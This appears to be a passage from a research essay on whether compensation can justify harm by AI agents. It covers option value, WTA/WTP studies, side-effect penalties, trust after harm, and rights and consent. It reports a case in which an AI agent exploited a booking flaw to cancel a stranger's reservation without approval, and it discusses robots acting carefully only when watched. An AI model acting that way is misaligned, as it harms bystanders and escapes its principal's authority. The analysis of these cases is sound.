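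The appraiser's $80 also doesn't reflect how uncertain the clock's value is. If the clock were certainly worth $80, the family would melt it and have $90. If it were equally likely to be worth $40 or $120, waiting would be worth $105. If it had a 1 in 20 chance of being worth $1,600 and were otherwise worthless, waiting would be worth $165.50. The clock's expected value is $80 in all three cases, so an appraiser who pays that amount underpays most when the clock has a small chance of being very valuable.

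The OECD points out that delay is useless if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. It is also useless if the news could not change the decision. For example, if the clock were worth either $100 or $160, the family would keep it either way. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that, in an all-or-nothing choice like this one, option value cannot exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Delay can also do damage. In the OECD's example of global warming, postponing action avoids an irreversible expense but allows irreversible warming.

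### Would a correct price include the option?

An economist would reply that the appraiser made a mistake. The compensability test is based on the smallest sum the family would accept, and a well-informed family would ask for $125. On this view, that sum should include the value of lost options, just as it includes other losses.

The reply is right for the clock, because everyone knows what the specialist might find, how likely each finding is and when it will come. Researchers have also estimated option values in more realistic cases, and the OECD describes several. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. A survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, found a larger effect. The compensation people wanted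 for committing at once, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement on average.

The reply fails when nobody can list the future uses, because the formula needs a set of possible values for *V* and a probability for each. A family that expects only to reread its letters at Christmas might accept $500 for them. Twenty years later, a daughter might need them to prove where her grandmother was born, or a doctor might find in them the first signs of an inherited illness. The family could not have charged for these uses, because it had not thought of them. The OECD makes a similar point about the many millions of species that nobody has yet screened.

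A designer could add a margin to the compensation to cover surprises. For some kinds of object, the margin could be based on records. An archive, for example, could count how often its old papers turned out to matter. Without such records, any margin is a guess. The OECD argues that waiting can still help when the probabilities are unknown, because it may reveal them. This is a reason not to burn the letters, but it gives no way to calculate the compensation for burning them.

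Not every old paper is priceless. People throw letters away all the time and rarely regret it, and most unforeseen uses never arise. But losing letters is irreversible, while a family that keeps them can still burn them later.

### Asking prices and offers

Even when people know exactly what they would use an object for, the price they put on it depends on whether they are asked to sell it or buy it. In a typical experiment, researchers give one person a mug and ask for the lowest price they would accept for it. They ask another person, who has no mug, for the most they would pay for one. The first figure, called willingness to accept, is usually much larger than the second, called willingness to pay.

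*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999; published in a journal in 2002) covered 45 studies on subjects ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The average WTA/WTP ratio was 7.17, but the median was 2.60 because a few experiments had very high ratios. The review left out one ratio of 2,858, from a study of food contaminated with salmonella. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found a smaller overall gap across 337 experiments in 76 studies, as reported in Hammitt's *Valuing Health Risks*.

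| Type of good | Horowitz and McConnell (mean) | Tunçel and Hammitt (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 1.6 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 5.1 |
| Public and non-market goods | 10.41 | 6.2 (environmental), 3.9 (other) |
| All goods | 7.17 | 3.3 |

Part of the difference comes from the averaging method. A geometric mean multiplies the ratios together and takes a root, which gives extreme values less influence. For ratios of 1, 2 and 32, the ordinary mean is 11.7 and the geometric mean is 4. The fall from 7.17 to 3.3 is therefore not evidence that the gap halved.

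The two reviews agree that hypothetical questions don't fully explain the gap, but they disagree about experiments designed to reward honest answers. In one such design, a person names a minimum price and the researcher draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least the minimum, the person sells at the offered price, and otherwise keeps the object. Anyone who exaggerates risks missing a good sale. Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps in experiments with incentives for honesty, while Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones. Tunçel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps among people experienced in valuing the good, whereas Horowitz and McConnell, in the earlier review, had judged the evidence on practice to be mixed.

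*What Can I Get For It?* (2014) reports no agreed explanation for the gap. One obvious limit is that people cannot pay more than they have, though they can ask for any amount. Hammitt notes that willingness to accept might even be infinite for a serious illness or death.

The published averages also leave out some people who refused to sell on any terms, though a single honest refusal is enough to make an action fail the compensability test. According to Horowitz and McConnell, a few studies discarded these refusals, which makes the reported averages too low. Horowitz and McConnell themselves excluded one safety survey because 81% of its respondents had refused.

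Willingness to accept is still the right measure for people who stand to lose something, but *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* warns that analysts usually pick the wrong measure, which can seriously bias their advice. The choice of measure also reflects who holds the right. Horowitz and McConnell estimate, very roughly, that if willingness to accept were seven times willingness to pay, seven times as much land would stay undeveloped when the public holds the development rights as when it has to buy them from landowners.

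The figure should also be what this family would accept for these letters. Suppose a designer knows only that the family would pay $150 to save them. Multiplying by the average ratios of 1.6, 3.3 and 10.41 gives $240, $495 and about $1,560. With a budget of $1,000, the designer could make the action pass or fail by choosing a ratio. The averages are a useful warning that offers to pay understate losses, but they are not useful for converting this family's offer into the amount it would accept.

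An agent has another reason to ask before it acts, because the random-offer method works only while the owner can still keep the object. Once the robot has burned the letters, a family that names too high a price no longer risks missing a sale, so nothing discourages it from exaggerating their value.

### As well off, but differently off

A family might give an honest price, receive it in full and still be right to feel that the money has not replaced the letters. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of compensation. *Means-replacing* compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as when a person who has lost a leg receives an artificial one. *Ends-displacing* compensation helps people pursue a different end that they value equally, as when a bereaved person receives a Mediterranean cruise. A large enough payment of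 the second kind leaves the person as well off as before, but "differently off".

Standard economic theory holds that a person who is indifferent between two outcomes has no reason to complain about getting either. Goodin answers that there are two kinds of indifference. A traveller may not mind which of two roads to take to Glasgow because the arrival time is the same, and being forced onto the other road changes very little. The same traveller may not mind whether to visit Glasgow or Edinburgh because both are equally enjoyable, but being sent to the other city changes the purpose of the trip.

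Paying for the vase is means-replacing compensation, because the neighbour can use the $40 to buy the same vase next door and put the flowers back in water. Goodin cares less that the market sets a fair price for such goods than that people can buy them again. Courts similarly treat unique goods differently from interchangeable ones such as wheat. If the vase was a wedding present, an identical one may hold flowers equally well, but it would not be the vase the couple received.

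For the letters, the $500 is ends-displacing compensation. It might pay for a holiday the family would enjoy just as much, but it cannot buy back the letters. Goodin counts keepsakes and works of art as irreplaceable because people value them for their history. Even so, whether a copy would do depends on why someone wants the letters. Good scans would replace them for a relative compiling a family tree, but not for a widow who wants the paper her husband wrote on. A robot that scans the letters before moving them near a fire would therefore make part of the loss replaceable.

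People's insurance choices fit the distinction. When thieves stole a Constable painting worth £100,000 from a church, it was insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that the church had never meant to sell it and could never have replaced it. The church had insured it for so little because money would have been of little use after the loss, not because it cared little about the painting.

Artists sell unique paintings every day, so an object can be irreplaceable without being priceless. Goodin accepts this, but thinks that choosing to give something up is different from being forced to exchange it. One reason is that people usually build their lives around certain projects, and a forced exchange disrupts those projects even if the new ones are equally good. When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents what payment would make up for having to move, 8% said that no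 price would. Goodin suspects that most of them would have admitted to being better off with £5 million, but meant that money could not replace lost friends.

Goodin still favours paying people for irreplaceable losses, since some compensation is better than none, but objects to using the payment to justify causing the loss. For example, paying £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper does not justify using that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying. The compensability test justifies harm in this way, because it lets the agent act whenever the predicted payment fits the budget. *The Irreplaceability of Place* goes further in the case of people who lose their homeland on small island states, arguing that both kinds of compensation fail there and that offering people different ends may sometimes add to the harm.

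### Protecting options without pricing them

Impact measures take another approach to unforeseen uses by protecting the ability to pursue many goals without estimating what any of them is worth. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does this even when its auxiliary goals are random. Turner found this surprising, since random goals contain no information about what the designer wants. A designer who uses them does not have to predict particular uses, such as a daughter needing her grandmother's letters.

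Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a clearer reason for protecting options. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. Their method therefore gives the agent extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task. When the current task ends in state *s*, that reward is

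$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big],$$

where *F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps it would take, γ is the discount factor and β sets how much future tasks matter. Each task consists of reaching one particular state, and all states are equally likely. (Before the task ends, the agent receives the same sum multiplied by 1 − γ at each step.)

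Suppose there are ten future tasks, each taking ten steps, and three of them need the vase. With γ = 0.99 and β = 10, the robot receives about 9.0 points if it finishes with the vase intact and 6.3 if it has broken the vase. It will break the vase only if doing so gains more than 2.7 points on the current task.

This simple version brings back the interference problem from the sushi restaurant, because eating the sushi rules out every future task that involves it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both have completed it, so the slower of the two determines the reward. If nothing happens by chance, the credit for each task is

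$$\min\big(\gamma^{N_i(s)},\, \gamma^{N_i(s')}\big),$$

with *s′* as the state the second agent has reached. The agent then gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the second agent could not have used it either. In this case the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

Suppose an agent could do four tasks by default, and its action rules out two of them but makes two others possible. A measure that only counted available tasks would not change, just as Heitzig and Potham's measure let two new goals make up for two lost ones. The future-task method gives credit only for the two original tasks that are still possible. AUP penalises both the losses and the gains, so new options don't cancel lost ones there either. But if the agent breaks a vase and obtains another, the tasks that need a vase become possible again and the future-task credit returns.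 The future-task method therefore comes close to Goodin's means-replacing standard.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in small gridworlds. In the hardest, two or three boxes stood between the agent and some coins, and the agent could collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it could never move them again. Collecting a coin was itself irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start had no more of that reward to lose, and it pushed every box into such a place. The future-task agent caused no side effects when it could calculate the reward exactly, but with three boxes the calculation ran out of memory. A version that estimated the reward with a neural network caused about one side effect per episode in that room, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

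Chance events cause another difficulty. Suppose a person about to walk through a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person is going to knock it over, and otherwise should not break the vase itself. To tell which case it is in, the agent would need to know what would happen this time if it did nothing. A simulation can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulation.

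As Alamdari and colleagues note, the future-task reward depends on the agent's own abilities, just as AUP's penalty does. If the robot locks the letters in a safe that only it can open, neither method counts the family's lost options.

The future-task method shares relative reachability's problem of giving every state equal weight. If a house is described by twenty yes-or-no facts, including whether the letters exist and whether yesterday's newspaper exists, there are about a million possible states. Half of them contain the letters and half contain the newspaper, so burning either one rules out half of the future tasks. The method also doesn't account for what people learn. If the specialist reports that the clock is worthless, its option value disappears and the family can melt it, but the robot's penalty for melting it stays the same.

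As with relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. The letters could then count for more than the newspaper, and the clock could count for less after the specialist's report. But people can only give feedback about uses they have thought of, so relying on feedback alone would bring back the problem with prices. Keeping some weight on every reachable state would protect unforeseen uses at least a little.

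## Does payment repair trust?

When a robot burns a family's letters, the family loses the letters and also learns something about the robot. A harm can damage the victim's holdings, meaning what they own and can do, and it can damage people's confidence in how the agent will behave next. The compensability test puts a price on the holdings. Payment can fully restore them without restoring confidence, because confidence depends on what people can infer about the agent, and a payment may give them no new evidence.

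### What people learn from a breakage

Suppose 90% of household robots are careful and break something in 1% of jobs. The other 10% are calculating. They treat damage as one more cost and break something in 20% of jobs. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart by looking. If 1,000 robots do one job each, the 900 careful ones cause 9 breakages and the 100 calculating ones cause 20. A neighbour who has just lost a vase should therefore put the chance that the robot is careful at 9 in 29. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

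$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{breakage}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.009}{0.029} \approx 0.31.$$

After the breakage, the neighbour's confidence has fallen from 90% to 31%, and the chance of damage on the robot's next job has risen from 2.9% to about 14%.

The robot's owner then pays the neighbour $40, the price of a new vase. If the owners of both kinds of robot always pay, the payment multiplies each term in the formula by 1, so the probability stays at 31%. The neighbour therefore has as much reason to worry as before.

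The price of the vase doesn't appear in the formula either. The loss of trust depends on how much more often calculating robots do this sort of thing than careful ones. Suppose a robot deliberately takes something worth $5, which careful robots do once in 10,000 jobs and calculating ones once in 100. The chance that it is careful falls to about 8%, far lower than after the accident with the $40 vase, though a budget in dollars would count the accident as worse.

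An economist might object that a neighbour who is certain of full payment every time has no reason to care which kind of robot is next door. That may be right for vases. But the same robot also carries boxes past the letters, and it can cause damage that nobody traces to it or that its owner can't afford. (The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people would fear some harms even if they knew that compensation would follow.)

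The owner could also pay for the neighbour's lost confidence. With $40 vases, the neighbour's expected loss per job has risen from $1.16 to $5.64, so the owner could add $4.48 for each future job. This would be an odd charge, because the breakage gave the neighbour a useful, more accurate idea of the danger and left the robot no more dangerous than before. Some of the loss also falls on people outside the transaction, such as the owners of careful robots whom the neighbours now turn away. The compensability test could in principle count their losses, but someone would have to identify the people affected.

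### When a fine becomes a price

The neighbour in this example draws conclusions from damage, but people also draw conclusions from the payment rule itself. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the child. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. Parents already paid about $380 a month, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In week 17 those centres dropped the fine without explanation.

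Averaging the figures for the individual centres gives the following numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When day-care centres began fining parents for late pickups, lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the centres removed the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data cannot rule out either.

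One explanation closely resembles the example of the two kinds of robot. Parents don't know whether the owner of the centre is severe and might expel a child, or mild and would never do worse than charge a small fine. While they are unsure, they limit their lateness. The fine convinces them that the owner is mild. They still believe this after the fine is removed, so they keep arriving late.

The other explanation is about social norms. Before the fine, parents might have thought of the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Afterwards, the teacher's staying late was a service with a price, and parents could buy as much of it as they liked. To account for the last four weeks, this explanation must also assume "Once a commodity, always a commodity," as Gneezy and Rustichini put it.

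In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe and complained that behavioural economists accept "sexy" findings too readily. Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the experiment with changes Rubinstein had suggested. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which again covered ten centres, lateness rose under a 10-shekel fine and rose further once the fine ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before the fine.

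Fines have had the opposite effect elsewhere. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 leisure centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. It also scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the family's income, and could exclude a child as a last resort. These changes all came at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. In an online survey about the day-care case, respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, although people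 don't always act as they say they would.

So putting a price on misconduct doesn't generally increase it. Gneezy and Rustichini never claimed that it did, and they expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. Their result suggests that a small fine can increase misconduct when it replaces a norm or an unspecified threat. The red-light case was different because drivers already faced a fine and only its size changed.

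The day-care fine went to the owner of the centre, and the teacher who stayed behind got nothing. Compensation goes to the victim, and who receives the money can affect how people behave. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, participants who failed owed the partner nothing, a small sum, or a sum in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but participants whom the researchers had classed as pro-social did less of the work when they could pay the partner instead, while the more selfish ones did more. When the payment went to the experimenter, the pro-social participants became more likely to do the task. Kornhauser and colleagues conclude that paying the partner had made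 failure look like one side of an exchange.

Putting a price on harm might displace the owner's guilt about it, even though the robot has no guilt to displace. An owner who now tells the robot to go around the neighbour's garden might stop bothering after reading in the manual that each crossing costs $3. Paying the neighbour directly is best for the neighbour's holdings, but it may also be the arrangement that most encourages the owner to think of the garden as something to rent.

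### Experiments on compensation and trust

None of these studies measured trust. *In Money we Trust?*, Desmet's 2011 doctoral thesis, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to others because one expects them to behave well, which is close to the usual definition among psychologists who measure trust. The thesis distinguishes trust based on calculation, which grows when someone reliably delivers what one wants, from trust based on understanding and sharing the other person's values. Dealings between strangers over money mostly involve the first kind, so payment has its best chance of repairing trust there.

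Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2014), in *More Money, More Trust?*, tested it on 115 students at Ghent University. Each participant had €20. A participant in the role of victim gave up €5, supposedly matched by another player, who then divided the €10. In fact the researchers had programmed the division. The other player kept €9 and gave the victim €1. Next, the other player paid the victim nothing more, or €4, which made the shares equal, or €14. Other participants only watched. Everyone then rated their trust in the player who had made the unfair division, on a scale from 1 to 7:

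| Payment after the unfair division | Victims' trust | Observers' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.31 | 2.69 |
| €4 (equal shares) | 4.51 | 3.80 |
| €14 (overcompensation) | 3.51 | 3.80 |

Exact compensation nearly doubled victims' trust score, but only to slightly above the middle of the scale. The experiment didn't measure trust before the unfair division, so we can't tell whether it recovered completely. Paying €10 more than the loss lowered victims' trust by a full point compared with exact compensation and made no difference to observers' trust. Haesevoets and colleagues suggest that people dislike unequal outcomes even when they come out ahead. To win back the neighbour's trust, a robot's owner might do better to pay $40 for a $40 vase than $140.

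These results are consistent with the Bayesian example, in which payment changed nothing because everyone paid. The players in Ghent could apparently have kept the money, so a victim who received €4 learned something about the person who sent it. Two further findings fit this reading. *In Money We Trust?* (Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk, 2011) found in a series of experiments that the effect of a larger payment on trust depended on how clear it was that the other person had meant to do wrong. In a game described in Desmet's thesis, victims could entrust money to the person who had wronged them. Larger payments led to more trust when that person had chosen to pay, but the size of the payment had no effect when a third party had forced it.

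The participants in all these experiments were judging other people, and the harm was an unfair split of a few euros. A victim might read less into a payment from a machine, since the machine may just be following a rule its manufacturer wrote.

### A place on a waiting list

An AI agent can lose people's confidence even when little money is at stake, as a case from Australia shows. In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne and runs an AI company, asked an agent to book gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks online, and had previously trusted it with emails and restaurant bookings. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) reports that the agent got around the gym's rules and booked classes months ahead. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up.

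In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) recounts how the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it reported. Bird asked it to put the other customer back, and it replied that it couldn't. He then had it write to the software provider about the flaw.

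The story relies on Bird's own account, from a blog post he has since deleted. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that many readers were sceptical because he sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government security agency, nevertheless issued advice based on the report. One case also can't show how often agents do such things.

If the account is accurate, the harm would easily pass the compensability test. The other customer lost a place in a queue for an exercise class, and a free class would probably have made up for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* calls the stakes low, and Bird said it was "not the end of the world". People were worried that the agent had been willing to try out a cancellation on a stranger. Bird had asked for a better place in the queue but had not approved this way of getting one.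 Giving the stranger a free class would not change anyone's estimate of what the agent would do with an unguarded hospital appointment system.

People may also judge other agents by what one agent does. If a receptionist deletes a customer's booking, the gym learns about that receptionist. But many assistants can run on the same model, so a cancellation by one is evidence about every assistant that uses that model. It is weaker evidence about later versions. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to do this sort of thing.

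### When payment is informative

Payment can still restore some trust if careful agents, or their owners, are more likely to pay than calculating ones. Suppose that after a breakage, owners of careful robots pay without being asked 90% of the time, and owners of calculating robots 30% of the time. An unprompted payment then raises the neighbour's estimate of the chance that the robot is careful from 31% to 57%, which is still far lower than it was before the breakage.

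Good behaviour afterwards can restore the remaining trust. A careful robot gets through a job without damage 99% of the time and a calculating one 80% of the time, so each harmless job is weak evidence of care. Raising the probability that the robot is careful from 31% back to 90% takes about 14 harmless jobs in a row, or about nine with the unprompted payment. This assumes that the robot behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. If a calculating robot is careful only in front of the neighbour, the jobs that the neighbour sees are very little evidence of care.

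An owner can also promise in advance to pay for damage. Suppose the owner earns $20 a job and offers to pay $400 for anything the robot breaks. The promise costs an average of $4 a job with a careful robot and $80 with a calculating one. An owner who knows the robot is calculating would lose money by making the offer, so the offer is a reason for confidence, provided the owner has the $400. Unlike the surprise €14 in Ghent, the promise puts the owner at risk before anyone knows whether there will be damage.

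Requiring every owner to post a bond best protects victims' holdings, but people then learn almost nothing about a particular robot from its owner's compliance. Voluntary payment is more informative but protects victims less reliably. It may also become less informative over time, because once owners notice that a quick $40 calms the neighbours, the owners of calculating robots have a good reason to pay quickly too.

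In the gym case, useful evidence would have to come from a change in the agent or in what it is allowed to do. If the provider fixes the flaw, no agent can cancel strangers' bookings that way again, but the fix is not evidence of what this agent would do with the next flaw it finds. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when those actions may affect other users. The other gym-goers would then need less confidence in the agent, but they would need some confidence in Andrew Bird, who would be approving its actions.

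## Does payment make it acceptable to violate a right?

Andrew Bird can give up his own place on a waiting list, but he cannot consent on behalf of the stranger whose reservation the agent cancelled. The neighbour whose garden the household robot crosses is in the same position as the stranger. If the robot takes the short cut while the neighbour is at work and leaves the grass exactly as it was, the neighbour has lost nothing and there is nothing to compensate, but nobody asked for the neighbour's permission.

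The compensability test and relative reachability both give this crossing a score of zero. The neighbour is no worse off, so the payment is $0 and the crossing passes under any budget. The robot has not lost access to any state, so relative reachability (with no discount for time) gives no penalty. Consent makes no difference to either score, because the garden is in the same state afterwards whether or not the robot had permission to cross it.

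A designer could add the missing fact to the state by recording, as yes or no, whether anything has ever crossed the garden uninvited. The robot could never change a yes back to a no, so an uninvited crossing would rule out half of all states and score 0.5, the same as burning the family's letters. But the designer would first have to decide that the record should cover walking across the lawn but not walking past the gate. That is a judgement about what the neighbour has a right to control, and impact measures were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

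### A field in Wisconsin

In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc.* (Bablitch, 1997), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar crossing. Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple, owned about 170 acres. In February 1994, Steenberg Homes had to deliver a mobile home to one of their neighbours. The private road to the site had a sharp curve and was covered in up to seven feet of snow, so the company wanted to cross the Jacques' field. It had asked several times, and they had always refused. On the morning of the delivery, the assistant manager asked how much money it would take. Mr Jacque replied that it was "not a question of money". Steenberg's employees then cleared a path through the snow on the field and hauled the home across.

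The jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages, a token sum that marks the breach of a right, and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge set aside the punitive award because Wisconsin courts did not normally allow punitive damages without a loss to compensate, but the state's Supreme Court restored it.

Bablitch wrote that the right to keep other people out is one of the most essential parts of owning land, and that it is hollow if the courts don't protect it. He retold an example from an English case of 1814, in which a man walks up and down outside a gentleman's window, looks in while the owner is at dinner, and then offers a halfpenny for all the harm he has done. The court held that an intentional trespass causes actual harm even if no one can measure it in dollars. It also reasoned that Steenberg had paid a $30 fine, and another $1 would hardly persuade a business that regularly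 delivers mobile homes to take the harder route next time.

The crossing was not quite as harmless as the robot's. The Jacques had already lost land worth more than $10,000 to other neighbours through adverse possession, a rule by which someone who uses land for long enough can come to own it, so they had a practical reason to turn people away. The court noted that repeated trespasses can threaten ownership.

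The compensability test could give either answer in this case. An agent that inspects the field finds no loss, so it crosses. An agent that takes Mr Jacque at his word concludes that no sum would be enough, so it stays off. The second agent reaches the right result, but only by treating his refusal as an infinite loss of well-being. The Jacques had the right to refuse even though they might have been better off with $10,000 and tracks in their snow.

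### Nozick's case for asking first

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures a person's rights as a boundary and considers whether others may cross it without consent if they compensate the person fully. His definition of full compensation is almost the same as the compensability test's, except that he assumes the victim takes reasonable steps to limit the loss.

One difficulty is that people who cross boundaries sometimes get away with it. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch the person, *G* the gain from crossing, *C* the compensation, *D* the personal strain of arrest and trial, and *E* the cost of the investigation and trial, which the person has to repay. Compensation is unlikely to deter the crossing if

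$$p\,(C + D + E) < (1 - p)\,G.$$

Suppose a robot's owner gains $60 from a boundary crossing, owes $100 in compensation and $50 in costs if someone traces the crossing, and feels no strain. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is $30 (20% of $150) and the expected gain is $48 (80% of $60), so the crossing is profitable. A legal system would need to add a penalty to deter it.

Nozick then argues that full compensation is unfair even if the authorities catch everyone, because the violator always keeps the whole gain. In the delivery example, the robots flatten $300 worth of the farmer's crops and save the company $2,000. If the farmer would accept $300 and the company would pay up to $2,000, they could negotiate any price between the two. If the company may damage the crops first and compensate the farmer afterwards, it always pays $300 and keeps the whole surplus of $1,700.

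Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, replies that making the crosser pay more would easily fix this. Splitting the surplus equally, for example, would give the farmer $1,150. This removes the unfairness, but someone other than the farmer still sets the price. Nozick points out that the best way to discover what price the two sides would have reached is to let them negotiate. The Jacques and Steenberg Homes did talk, and the Jacques would not accept any price.

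Nozick's argument from fear is harder to answer with a larger payment. If you hear that a stranger broke an arm and collected $2,000, you might think the stranger lucky. But if a man says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. An attacker could compensate his victim for this fear as well as for the arm, but nobody would compensate the others who feared an attack that never came. Nozick would not, however, spend a month in fear if he knew that someone might take his car and compensate him fully for it.

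By the same argument, the compensability test misses fear caused by a rule, because it prices only individual actions. Suppose a town lets robots enter bedrooms at night as long as their owners pay for any damage, and each of its 10,000 residents would need $5 a year to make up for the worry. The permission costs the residents $50,000 a year, but the test assigns each visit a fear cost of zero because cancelling that visit alone would not calm anybody.

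Nozick is not fully satisfied with this argument, because it is puzzling that people fear an event they know will leave them no worse off on balance. He suggests that people fear parts of an outcome, such as the pain, and not the outcome as a whole. He also concedes that people who grew up with random assaults might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for prohibiting assault.

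Sobel objects that fear alone cannot turn a permitted act into a violation of rights. Libertarians like Nozick recognise strong rights over one's body and property but few duties to help others. People may reasonably fear that nobody will rescue them if they fall down a well, but these libertarians don't conclude that passers-by must compensate them. This is a good objection to Nozick, but a designer who doesn't share his libertarian premises can count widespread fear as a disadvantage of the rule.

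### When nobody can ask everyone

Despite these arguments, Nozick rejects prohibiting every crossing without prior consent, because people could then never be sure of avoiding punishment, however careful they were. Asking for consent is also sometimes impossible. A person may know that an action will harm somebody without knowing whom, or the victim may be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence.

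Nozick therefore allows some crossings with compensation, but only if asking is impossible or very costly and people would not fear the act. He requires the obstacle to be something other than the victim's refusal, so Steenberg Homes could not have argued that the Jacques' stubbornness made negotiation too expensive.

A rule based only on efficiency would permit more. If it cost $12 to reach the neighbour and $10 to settle a claim afterwards, the robot should cross without asking. Nozick thinks such a small saving is not enough and that the benefits have to be "great enough", but admits he has no precise principle for deciding when they are. The exception also covers fewer cases for software than for people, because an agent that knows whose garden it is can send a message for almost nothing, although a neighbour who receives fifty requests a day may stop reading them.

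Risk makes the problem worse, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. In Nozick's tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no obvious threshold below which a risk doesn't count. Nozick considers three policies: prohibit the risky act, compensate the people it actually harms, or compensate everyone it puts at risk. The last may be the fairest, but it would be very cumbersome. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a $40 vase in each of a hundred homes, its owner would owe each household four cents, and sending each payment would probably cost more than that.

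Sobel shows how much a strict consent rule would forbid. He imagines that driving, mowing lawns and making toasters release a pollutant that lands on people without their consent and does nothing except make them itch once a year. If each exposure were as hard to justify as taking someone's spare kidney, most industry and transport would have to stop, and perhaps most uses of fire. A household robot hums, raises dust and points its camera towards other people's windows. If it needed consent for all of this, it could do no more than a robot whose impact penalty counts every change it makes to the weather.

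The view that payment makes a violation acceptable handles such cases better, and Sobel defends it at some length before rejecting it. Small intrusions require only small payments. Someone who pushes a stranger out of the path of a bus owes nothing, because the stranger is glad to have been pushed. Nobody ends up worse off, so it is hard to say who could complain.

But the approach has no good way to deal with people who refuse every offer. Sobel's example is a rich man like Howard Hughes, who is terrified of contamination and would not accept any sum for slightly dirtier air. If polluters have to compensate everyone fully, he alone can shut down a factory. The compensability test has the same flaw, since one infinite payment makes the total infinite. Compensation may also fail after the event. A billion people might each accept a little money for a one-in-a-billion chance of death, but no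 payment can compensate whoever dies.

A designer could remove Hughes's veto over the factory by replacing people's own preferences with an official measure of welfare. Sobel notes that this would allow the paternalism that Nozick wanted to exclude. It would also remove the Jacques' veto over their field, because an official measure would presumably find that a path through the snow did them no harm.

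### The hiker and the cabin

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the high mountains. The backpacker smashes a window of a locked, empty cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. Feinberg borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating a right, which means acting against it wrongly. He thinks the backpacker is plainly justified, and so has infringed the owner's rights without violating them.

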